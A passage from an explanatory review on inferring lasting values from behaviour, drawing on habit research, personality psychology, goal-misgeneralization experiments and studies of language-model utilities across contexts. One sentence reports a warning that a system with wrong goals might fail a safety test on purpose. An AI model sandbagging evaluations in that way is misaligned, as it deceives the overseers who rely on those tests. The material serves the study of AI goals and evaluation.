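They conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always override this association. The instructions also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which the model may have taken as a hint. So the remaining attraction could be a weak value, an association or a misunderstanding. Making the route with the key one step longer, then two, would show how many extra steps the agent will take for the key. If it only uses the key to choose between equally long routes, it should switch at the first extra step.

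### Habits

People and animals continue a habitual act even when they no longer want its result. Psychologists therefore test for habits by making the result worthless, a method called *outcome devaluation*. The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with a drug that made the rats sick and returned them to the lever. The lever no longer delivered anything, because receiving the food could have taught the rats to stop pressing. Rats with only moderate training pressed less, so they had been pressing to get the food.

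A full stomach could also make an animal press less. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this by feeding each mouse the flavour it had worked for and another flavour on different days. Briefly trained mice pressed less after eating the flavour they had earned than after eating the other one.

The test is less reliable in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, review a study in which people who had eaten their fill of a snack kept pressing a key for it after three days of training, but not after one. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two of them, most people kept pressing even after one day, and the researchers concluded that habits can form very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the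 test with 107 students, using money instead of food, so that earning the devalued outcome meant losing money. Far fewer people kept pressing, and the length of training still made no difference. Students who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to keep pressing.

An observer can therefore mistake a goal for a habit. If the driver leaves her usual metre of space even where doing so blocks an exit, the observer must check that she has noticed the exit before calling it a habit.

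Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for AI agents. An agent may keep working for a worthless outcome because its trained response is too strong, or because it never properly learned which act produces which outcome. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, devalue the outcome, and check what each copy has learned about it. They would then switch off the part of the network that links the cue to the response. If an overly strong habit is the cause, the agent should become sensitive to the outcome again. They rely mainly on this last step because agents can solve a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone rules out few explanations. But the step works only if researchers can locate the habit in the network.

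Langosco and colleagues give a purely behavioural test. They ask whether an agent's path τ is more probable if it is pursuing some reward function R or if it is following some fixed policy d:

Σ p(τ | R) η(R) against Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The answer depends on η, the prior probabilities that the observer assigns to the reward functions and fixed policies. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the observer can't infer these probabilities from the behaviour itself.

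### Nothing else the agent could do

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so lying still is the best it can do, and its behaviour fits the craving perfectly, but it would fit any other craving equally well. Similarly, a driver whose van is too wide for tight spaces has a clean record because the van can't fit into them.

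To fix this, the observer can supply the missing ability, for example by lending her a small car, or look for the ability where the value isn't at stake, such as in an empty car park. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an *ability*, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a *disposition*, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that applies this idea to language models. It measures an agent's abilities in separate tests, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. Such tests measure ability only if the agent is trying, and Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals might fail a safety test on purpose.

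The task can also make the choice irrelevant. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze with no cheese in it, and another in which every path leads to the same black hole. In each maze, all behaviour is equally good, so even repeated trials provide no evidence about what a mouse wants.

### A circumstance that all the tasks share

If every street the driver uses has a traffic warden, the observer needs to watch her on a street without one. This is simple once somebody has thought of wardens, but circumstances that never change are easy to overlook.

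Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The varied obstacles had taught the agent to play well, but gave it no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

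Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repetition of the experiment in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that it kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position varied across quite a large area during training. So the amount of variation needed differs from case to case.

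*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training may still produce an agent with the wrong goal when too few levels distinguish that goal from the right one. Suppose the best way to pursue the wrong goal is also the best way to pursue the right one, except in a share α of training levels. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, and training can stop at any agent within ε of that best average, then training may stop at this agent.

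They instead propose to keep choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They prove that an agent whose largest shortfall is small will perform nearly as well as possible on the right goal in any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

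An observer can't copy this approach directly, because measuring the driver's shortfall requires knowing what she values. The observer can instead list the rival explanations and look for errands on which they predict different choices, but this only distinguishes between explanations on the list.

### One value, different acts

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a value because the behaviour varies. A driver who wants her neighbours to be able to get their cars out may leave a metre's gap on one street, close the gap on another and park round the corner on a third. Her parking differs on each street, but it always leaves the neighbours able to get out. An observer using an invariance method will find her value only if they describe her choices by that effect.

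Varying ability can look like varying motivation. In Arghal and colleagues' basic mazes, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. The goal was the same, so this drop does not show that the model cared less about reaching it in a large maze.

Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. The driver may block a van because she thinks its owner has abandoned it. To allow for such errors, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. That figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs. Only about 70% of the reconstructed squares were correct, and in an open maze two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some bad moves will be right on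 a wrong map just by chance.

With a person, the observer can correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. If the driver moves her car as soon as she hears that the van's owner is coming back, her earlier choice wasn't evidence that she doesn't care.

### Goals that outlast their training

A goal learned for one task can also persist into later tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and 96 learned a first goal and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

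The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though the training rewarded only one object at a time and so could have left them choosing erratically. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the larger the difference between two objects' scores, the more likely the agent was to choose the higher-scoring one. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the rest.

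Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all weights start at 0, and the agent notices every feature equally.

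| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the middle row, the red cross is worth 2 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training has to add only 2 more, which it splits between red and cross. It does not reduce the diamond's weight. In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others. The model's average prediction error was 0.151 across 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. The error rose to 0.204 for a version that ignored the first stage, but only to 0.153 for one that ignored the order of the stages.

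The agents found their way through new mazes, so they had learned more than a fixed series of movements. By the definition used here, the preference for blue objects is a lasting value across these mazes, although it began as a task goal. An observer who saw only the second stage, where each maze contained a single red cross, would have missed this preference. However, the second stage only removed the blue diamonds and didn't penalise the agents for reaching them, so the agents had no reason to unlearn the preference. Brown and Young also used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so these results may not apply to other systems.

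### Which goal does the behaviour show?

Even if every test suggests that an agent is pursuing a goal, the observer still has to say which one. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that an observer can always add another condition to the description of a goal. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a chosen model fits a system rather than revealing an objective property of the system.

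They doubt that looking inside the system will settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a program that examined the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is weak evidence, because another method might have succeeded. Arghal and colleagues recovered the approximate position of the goal square from their model's internal activity, but an agent can represent where something is without wanting it.

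The best reply is that a description need only predict behaviour across a stated range of tasks, even though no finite record excludes every finer description. Two descriptions that predict the same behaviour throughout that range are interchangeable there, and any task on which their predictions differ can distinguish them. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which favours "find the yellow thing" over "find the line". Brown and Young's scores could be tested in a similar way, because they could have failed on the pairs left out of the fit. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating goals as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

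On this reply, an agent's goal depends on the range of tasks and the list of candidate goals being considered. Before the test with the gem, both descriptions of the agent's goal fitted its training, and more mazes with yellow lines would not have distinguished them. An observer can safely ignore such a difference within one range of tasks, but it may determine what the agent does outside that range.

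## Dividing behaviour into stable, situational and random parts

Psychologists were trying to explain inconsistent behaviour long before machine-learning researchers were. They usually observe many people in the same situations, score each person in each situation, and work out where the differences between the scores come from. The observer doesn't need to know anyone's task goal or assume that people maximise a reward. But this method only divides up the differences in behaviour, and the observer still has to decide whether any part reflects a value.

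### The person-situation debate

In the 1920s, researchers tested the honesty of 8,000 schoolchildren. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’* recounts that children who readily inflated their scores on a written test did not reliably cheat on a puzzle. Soon afterwards, Theodore Newcomb compared daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time someone worked or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, where 1 means that behaviour in one situation perfectly predicts behaviour in another and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it. According to *Integrative Science of the Person*, the low correlation shocked Newcomb, who eventually became a social psychologist.

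In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that such results were typical. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, summarises his view as the claim that people behave too inconsistently for broad personality traits to describe them accurately. If he was right, seeing a driver park considerately outside her office would hardly help us predict how she parks near a friend's house. Psychologists who worked on personality tests strongly disagreed.

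Much of the disagreement faded when psychologists compared averages instead of single acts. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, trace this strategy to the Spearman-Brown formula, which is about a century old. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, then two averages, each over n different situations, correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With Newcomb's r of 0.14, averages over 10 situations correlate at 0.62 and averages over 50 at 0.89. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides of the debate were right. Traits predict a person's typical behaviour over long periods very well, but they predict her behaviour at a given moment rather poorly. A driver's average parking behaviour over a year can therefore be very stable, even though how she parks on one street is a poor guide to how she will park on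 the next.

### Four parts of a score

An average hides how a person's behaviour varies around it. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists first developed to measure the reliability of tests, keeps that variation and divides it up. Measured from the overall average, each score is

score = agent + task + agent-by-task + error.

The agent part is how far an agent's average over all tasks lies above or below the overall average. The task part is how much a task raises or lowers scores in general. The agent-by-task part, or *interaction*, is what is specific to this agent in this task. In *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, Lakey (2016) computes it as the agent's score on the task minus the agent's average, minus the task's average, plus the overall average. Error is the variation in scores when the same agent repeats the same task.

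Suppose an observer rates how much room two drivers leave for other cars, from 0 to 10, on three errands.

| Driver | Friend's street | Office car park | Corner shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Erik | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Both drivers leave less room at the office, but Dina leaves 4 points more than Erik on every errand, so the interaction is zero everywhere. For example, Dina's score on her friend's street gives 8 − 7 − 6 + 5 = 0. To find the shares, we square each part and add up the squares over the six scores. The agent part gives 24 and the task part gives 4, so 86% of the variation lies between the drivers and 14% between the errands.

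Two other drivers on the same errands look quite different:

| Driver | Friend's street | Office car park | Corner shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gus | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Here the drivers have the same average, and so do the errands, so the agent and task parts are both zero and all of the variation is interaction. An observer who compared averages would conclude that Faye and Gus are the same, and one who looked for behaviour that never changes would find none in either driver.

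Interactions between person and situation are often large in real data. In the early 1960s, Endler and Hunt asked people how anxious they would feel in situations such as starting a long car trip, giving a speech or receiving a police summons. Lakey reports that across 22 samples, the interaction accounted for 17% of the variance, persons for 8% and situations for 7%. For the Big Five personality traits, one study found that each of the three parts accounted for about 12%. Another found about 20% for persons, 20% for the interaction and 12% for situations.

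### If-then profiles

The pattern in Faye's scores could still be an accident, as she may have been late on the day she parked at the office. To check, the observer has to watch the same errands again. If her scores are now 7, 3 and 5, the pattern is probably lasting, but if they are 3, 7 and 5, it was mostly chance. With only one score for each driver on each errand, the observer can't separate the interaction from the error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own design, which has one observation for each combination of patient, model and form of prompt.

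Mischel and Shoda describe a study that did collect repeated observations. Researchers watched children aged 7 to 13 at a summer camp for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child behaved when another child teased or threatened them, when another child made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. They then compared each child's behaviour with the average for all the children in the same situation, which removed tendencies the children shared, such as becoming more aggressive when teased.

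One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was at his most aggressive when another child was friendly. To see whether such profiles lasted, the researchers compared two separate sets of observations of each child. If the profiles were noise, the correlations between the two sets would average zero.

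| Behaviour | Average correlation between a child's two profiles |
|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 |
| Compliance | 0.41 |
| Whining | 0.28 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 |

All four averages were significantly above zero. The profiles were clearly real for aggression and compliance, but the last two averages were too low to help much in predicting an individual child's behaviour.

Mischel and Shoda call these *if-then* patterns, in which a person does X if A happens but Y if B happens. They argue that averaging over situations throws away what is most distinctive about a person. In data on the conscientiousness of 63 college students, those who saw themselves as consistent did not behave more consistently across situations than the others. But their if-then profiles were stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the profiles of students who saw themselves as inconsistent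 were hardly stable.

#### One concern behind a changing profile

An if-then profile may come from a value that never changes. Suppose Faye cares about local residents and Gus cares about office staff, and each driver's score is

2 + 6 × (the share of nearby cars that belong to people the driver cares about).

All the cars on the friend's street belong to residents, all those at the office belong to staff, and half the shop's customers are residents and half are staff. These proportions give exactly the scores in the second table. Each driver has one fixed concern, but it appears entirely in the interaction because it matters on some errands and not others.

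Lakey describes evidence for the same mechanism in judgements of other people. Researchers gave participants descriptions of more than 100 people and asked how supportive each person would be. Some gave more weight to agreeableness, for example, and others to different traits. When two participants have fixed but different weights, their disagreement about who is supportive will change from one description to the next.

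The observer can find Faye's concern only by describing the errands in terms of who owns the cars. Sorting them by distance or time of day might hide it. Lakey illustrates this problem with two simulated tables of depression scores, which contain the same numbers in different arrangements. Both tables group people into two types and stressful events into two kinds. In one, each type of person reacts strongly to a different kind of event, so comparing types and kinds captures the whole interaction. In the other, every person still reacts strongly to two of the four events, but these don't match the categories. The averages for each combination of type and kind are therefore equal, and an observer who looked only at them would conclude there was no interaction.

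### Changes from day to day

*Latent state-trait theory* divides a person's scores over time. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* sets out the model as

score = trait + state + error.

The trait part stays the same over time. The state part is the person's real departure from the trait on one occasion, including the effect of the situation and the person's own reaction to it. The *consistency* coefficient is the trait's share of the total variance, and the *occasion-specificity* coefficient is the state's share. If the variances are 4 for the trait, 3 for the state and 3 for error, consistency is 0.4 and occasion specificity is 0.3.

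Depending on the study design, variation labelled "state" can include lasting differences. If an observer sees Faye once on each errand and treats the errands as three occasions, her lasting if-then profile will count as state. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* avoids this by testing people on the same 24 tasks twice. A trick that helps someone with one task raises their score on it both times, whereas tiredness affects many tasks on the same day. The model can therefore separate general ability, skill at particular tasks, temporary states and error.

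### Individuality in word ratings

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) applied the four-part model to language models. They treated words as the tasks and asked ten models to rate 107,083 of them on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. Each model rated every word five times on every scale, which produced about 74.9 million ratings.

On average, 32.1% of the variance reflected agreement between the models about the words. Another 16.9% was specific to the combination of model and word, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems. The rest was noise and each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. In data simulated without any interaction between model and word, the model-by-word share stayed below 0.033%, so chance can't explain the result.

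Each model's peculiarities were also related across scales. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 scales than from those of other models. On average, its own ratings explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that the models have stable if-then profiles, but the profiles describe how models rate words rather than what they value. A model that gives "theft" an unusually low morality rating may be just as willing as other models to help a thief. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these unusual ratings predict behaviour or persist when the word appears in a context. The models also gave their ratings without a deployment context, meaning the larger task a model is performing when it makes a choice.

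The five repetitions of each scale used the same instructions, so a peculiar reaction to those instructions would look like a stable trait of the model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used in those runs.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a measurement that researchers take from a model with a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity. Stable differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in this measurement. Differences in how the models reacted to *wrappers*, the text placed around the test items, accounted for far more.

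Generalizability theory predicts what more data would achieve. When agents are compared on their averages over n tasks, the share of the differences that belongs to the agents themselves is

agent / (agent + (agent-by-task + error) / n),

where each word stands for the variance of that part. (This is the Spearman-Brown formula in another form.) In the probe study, items and wrappers both play the part of tasks. With one wrapper and one sample of items, the share was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, but an unlimited number of wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

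### Reddit users and simulated people

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people themselves vary. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts, each from a different *subreddit* (a forum on one topic). Two programs extracted features from every post, one by matching words against lists and the other with a language model. GPT-4o then used the features to fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author. This produced scores on 26 dimensions, including the ten kinds of value in Schwartz's survey.

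Harry and colleagues report that 72% to 74% of the variance was within persons and 26% to 28% was between persons. They call the larger share occasion specificity, but it includes measurement error, which latent state-trait theory keeps separate. They argue that error can't explain the result because the shares were so similar for all 26 dimensions.

That similarity is a warning sign. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that a user's average contains sampling error, which inflates the between-person share. If the scores were pure noise with a variance of 1, averages of three posts would still have a variance of ⅓, and an uncorrected calculation would give a between-person share of ⅓ / (⅓ + 1) = 25%. The reported shares for the scores based on word lists were close to this, at 25% to 27%.

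In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) cite the original figure of 72% to 74%, but correct for this inflation in their own analysis. The correction lowers the between-person share to about 1%, averaged over five personality traits. When Harry and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring the same posts on the same dimension, the average correlation was only 0.06. With agreement this poor, we can't tell how much of the remaining 99% is real change and how much is error, so the 1% figure doesn't show that people have almost no lasting traits.

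Harry and Feng use the data to criticise *personas*, the written profiles that researchers give to language models to simulate people. They divide behaviour into stable traits, the situation, and the identity that the situation brings out, such as parent or employee. They then have Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate the Reddit users in three ways.

| Source of scores | Share of variance between persons |
|---|---|
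| Real posts | 1% |
| Fixed persona | 91% |
| Fixed persona, with the subreddit named | 80% |
| Identity chosen to suit the subreddit | 29% |

The simulated people with fixed personas were much too uniform, though noise in the real scores probably exaggerates the difference. Choosing an identity for each subreddit brought the average closer to the real figure, but accuracy varied by trait. The share was almost exactly right for extraversion and between 49% and 59% for three of the other traits.

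None of the three methods captured how a particular user reacted to a particular subreddit. The correlations between simulated and real reactions averaged 0.026 or less, below the level of about 0.04 that the test could reliably detect. Harry and Feng also prove that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce these reactions if its writer knows nothing about them beyond what the person's general type and demographic details would suggest.

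Most of the argument depends on that assumption. A persona for Faye could state that she leaves room on residential streets but not at the office, and this fixed description would produce different behaviour on different errands. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's responses in several contexts could violate their assumption. Their proof therefore applies to personas that leave out the if-then profile, and doesn't rule out describing people by something that lasts.

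### Why the shares depend on the sample

The share of variance that belongs to agents depends on which tasks the observer sees, as well as on the agents themselves. If the observer never sees Faye and Gus at the office, the remaining scores are 8 and 5 for Faye and 2 and 5 for Gus. The drivers' share of the variation rises from zero with all three errands to half, with the other half in the interaction, even though neither driver has changed.

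Some situations also leave little room for differences. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* describes *strong* situations, where norms or conventions lead nearly everyone to act alike, and *weak* ones, where people follow their own inclinations. It compares strong situations to exam questions that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between students. On streets with traffic wardens, for example, considerate and inconsiderate drivers will get similar scores, so the agent part will be small.

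The size of the agent part also depends on which agents are sampled. If every driver in the sample stops for pedestrians on every errand, stopping has no variance. It becomes part of the overall average, and the agent part is zero even if all the drivers care deeply about pedestrians. Similarly, a value that developers train into every language model would not show up as a difference between models. To detect it, an observer would have to include agents that lack it, or compare what the agents do with what they would do without it.

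### Stable scores that are not values

A large agent part doesn't prove that the agent has a value either, because the calculation assigns any constant difference to the agent, whatever its cause. Dina's lead of 4 points over Erik might come from her smaller car or, if the drivers rated themselves, from her preference for high numbers.

Kriegmair and Wulff try to avoid this problem by setting aside each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings and looking for individuality only in the interaction. This removes a preference for high numbers, but it would also remove a real value that affected every answer equally, such as general severity in moral judgements.

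Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a different source of stable scores. They gave eight language models two standard questionnaires about Schwartz's values. For each of 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas, they also measured how likely each model was to produce each of five possible replies. Earlier research had linked the replies to values by asking people how closely each reply resembled their own thinking.

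The two questionnaires ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. But the ranking based on replies correlated with the questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28, and the gap remained when Song and colleagues allowed for the length of the replies. A model also gave similar answers to different questions about the same value on the questionnaires, but this consistency disappeared in the replies.

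Part of the reason seems to be that the wording of the questionnaires often makes clear which value a question is about, so a model can give the socially desirable answer each time. When Song and colleagues rewrote the questions to make the value less obvious, the answers became less consistent. People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, helped predict which of the replies they identified with.

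## Do language models keep the same values when the task changes?

Questionnaires are a poor guide to how language models reply to real requests, so many researchers study choices instead. They offer a model two outcomes at a time and infer its values from its choices. The choices are very consistent in that format, but less consistent when the model makes the same choice while writing a news article or after reading irrelevant text.

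### Fitting a utility to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that language models have stable values. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent.

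A *utility* is a number that stands for how much a model favours an outcome. To find the numbers, Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of outcome x varies a little from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

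Suppose a model picks a cure for a disease over a new school 84% of the time, and the school over a parrot 69% of the time. If all outcomes vary equally, we can convert these percentages into distances on a scale using Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the cure is 1 unit above the school and the school is half a unit above the parrot. The cure is then 1.5 units above the parrot, so the model should pick it over the parrot 93% of the time. If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If it usually picks the parrot, its preferences are circular and no single scale fits them.

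We can estimate the distances in this example because the model's choices varied. If it had picked the cure over the school every time, we would know which it prefers but not by how much.

Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, became rarer and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices they had left out of the fit.

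Utilities also imply *exchange rates*, meaning how many units of one thing have the same utility as a given amount of another. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of each thing. If a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They inferred roughly this rate for GPT-4o, though a model's answers to direct questions may contradict any such preference.

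These utilities persist across many changes in how the questions are presented. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks that Mazeika and colleagues made: translation into seven languages, different capitalisation, phrasing and labels, and unrelated text before the question. But none of these changes gives the model a different task.

### The same choice inside a news article

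Trhlik and colleagues tested five models in different deployment contexts. They told each model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave it no context. They set the context in one line before the question and, in another line after it, told the model to reason within that context. The model could then write a few hundred words before choosing. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

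In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have standard measures. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model's choices differed between the two contexts by more than chance would explain. The choices differed this much in 37% of the 300 tests, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone.

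Two further checks on Llama-3.3-70B tested whether any small change would have the same effect. Changing the context had shifted the model's choices in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Rewording the question shifted them in 3 of 30 (10%). Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, shifted them in 8 of 150 (5%), no more than expected by chance. The rewording result rests on only three shifts, but the gap between rewording and context is probably too wide to be chance.

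Every model ranked Global South countries higher when writing a vlog, and Global North countries higher when given no context, than it did on average across the five contexts. Asking the question without a context therefore gave a preference near one end of the model's range rather than its average.

The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including lives saved, money, animal welfare, more power for AI systems, world events and the model's own survival. The broad order barely depended on context, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by more than chance would explain between at least one pair of contexts. This figure overstates how much the rankings changed, because each outcome could move in any of ten pairs. Between any single pair, 21.9% of outcomes moved on average.

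| Model | Country tests that shifted | Outcome ranks that shifted, per pair of contexts | Average change in rank, out of 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 12% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 18% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35% | 29% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 33% | 2.6 |

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest number of statistically significant shifts and the smallest Llama model has the fewest. But the last column shows that outcomes moved about as far in the smallest Llama model as in Claude, so fewer of its shifts may be significant because its choices are noisier.

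#### How much of the change in exchange rates is noise?

Exchange rates varied more across contexts than rankings did. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the exchange rate in all five contexts by dividing one fitted utility by the other. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

Dividing the largest of five estimates by the smallest exaggerates any variation, including noise. Even if a model's values never changed, the five estimates would differ a little, so the ratio would always be above 1. Trhlik and colleagues also report a typical ratio of 1.55 between two contexts. If the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, the largest of five differs from the smallest by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, and any two differ by about 1.1. The largest-to-smallest ratio of 2.47 and the typical ratio of 1.55 then both imply that the rate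 in a given context is usually within a factor of about 1.5 of its average.

Some of the larger changes probably come from dividing by small numbers. Utilities are measured relative to "no change", which is set to zero. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, hardly any choices change, but every rate with that outcome in the denominator doubles. This may explain why the rates for one pair in twenty changed at least 155-fold in Mistral Small 4. When Trhlik and colleagues always divided by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, the rates for human lives changed by a factor of about 1.9.

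Trhlik and colleagues tested rewording and temperature only on the country rankings, so we don't know how much exchange rates would vary within a single context. They also use a ratio of utilities, which differs somewhat from the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues defined. Such a ratio shows how many units of one thing are worth one unit of another only if utility rises in proportion to quantity, and Mazeika and colleagues found that it rises with the logarithm of quantity. The experiment is good evidence that models weigh outcomes differently in different contexts, but the figure of 2.47 is a poor guide to how many lives or dollars a model would trade.

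#### A changed preference, or a guess about the reader?

A model that picks one country in a school essay and another in a vlog may prefer different countries in the two tasks, or it may be predicting what a teacher or a viewer expects. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open and point out that context matters in either case. That is true for someone who has to rely on the article, but an observer looking for lasting values needs to know which explanation is correct.

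Pleasing the expected reader may be part of a model's task goal R, just as impressing a passenger is part of the driver's. The model's choices can therefore change with the context while its lasting values θ stay the same. Nobody measured what each model thought its readers wanted, so an observer can't subtract R to isolate θ.

Context shifted choices in 31% of the tests about two measurable traits, democracy and life expectancy, compared with 40% for matters of taste. Life expectancy doesn't depend on whether the answer appears in an essay or a vlog, so context must affect something besides values, such as how the model reasons or which facts it recalls. But the effect on the measurable traits was small. The gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries moved by 0.4 places for these traits and 1.9 places for matters of taste.

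An experimenter can also state the goal outright. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a task in which a speaker has to comment on a friend's cake, poem or presentation. The speaker's true opinion is between one and five stars. They assumed that the speaker chooses words to maximise

ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression,

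where the last term rewards words that make the speaker seem to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Fitting the weights to a model's choices is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

When Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, kind or both, the weights on these goals shifted in the expected directions, and by more than they did for people given the same goals in an earlier study. People trying to be both kind and informative about a one-star cake tend to say something indirect, such as that it was "not amazing", which serves both aims. The models' larger shifts suggest that an assigned goal displaces more of their usual balance, so watching a model under one such instruction would reveal more about the instruction than about the model.

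### More of what the model prefers

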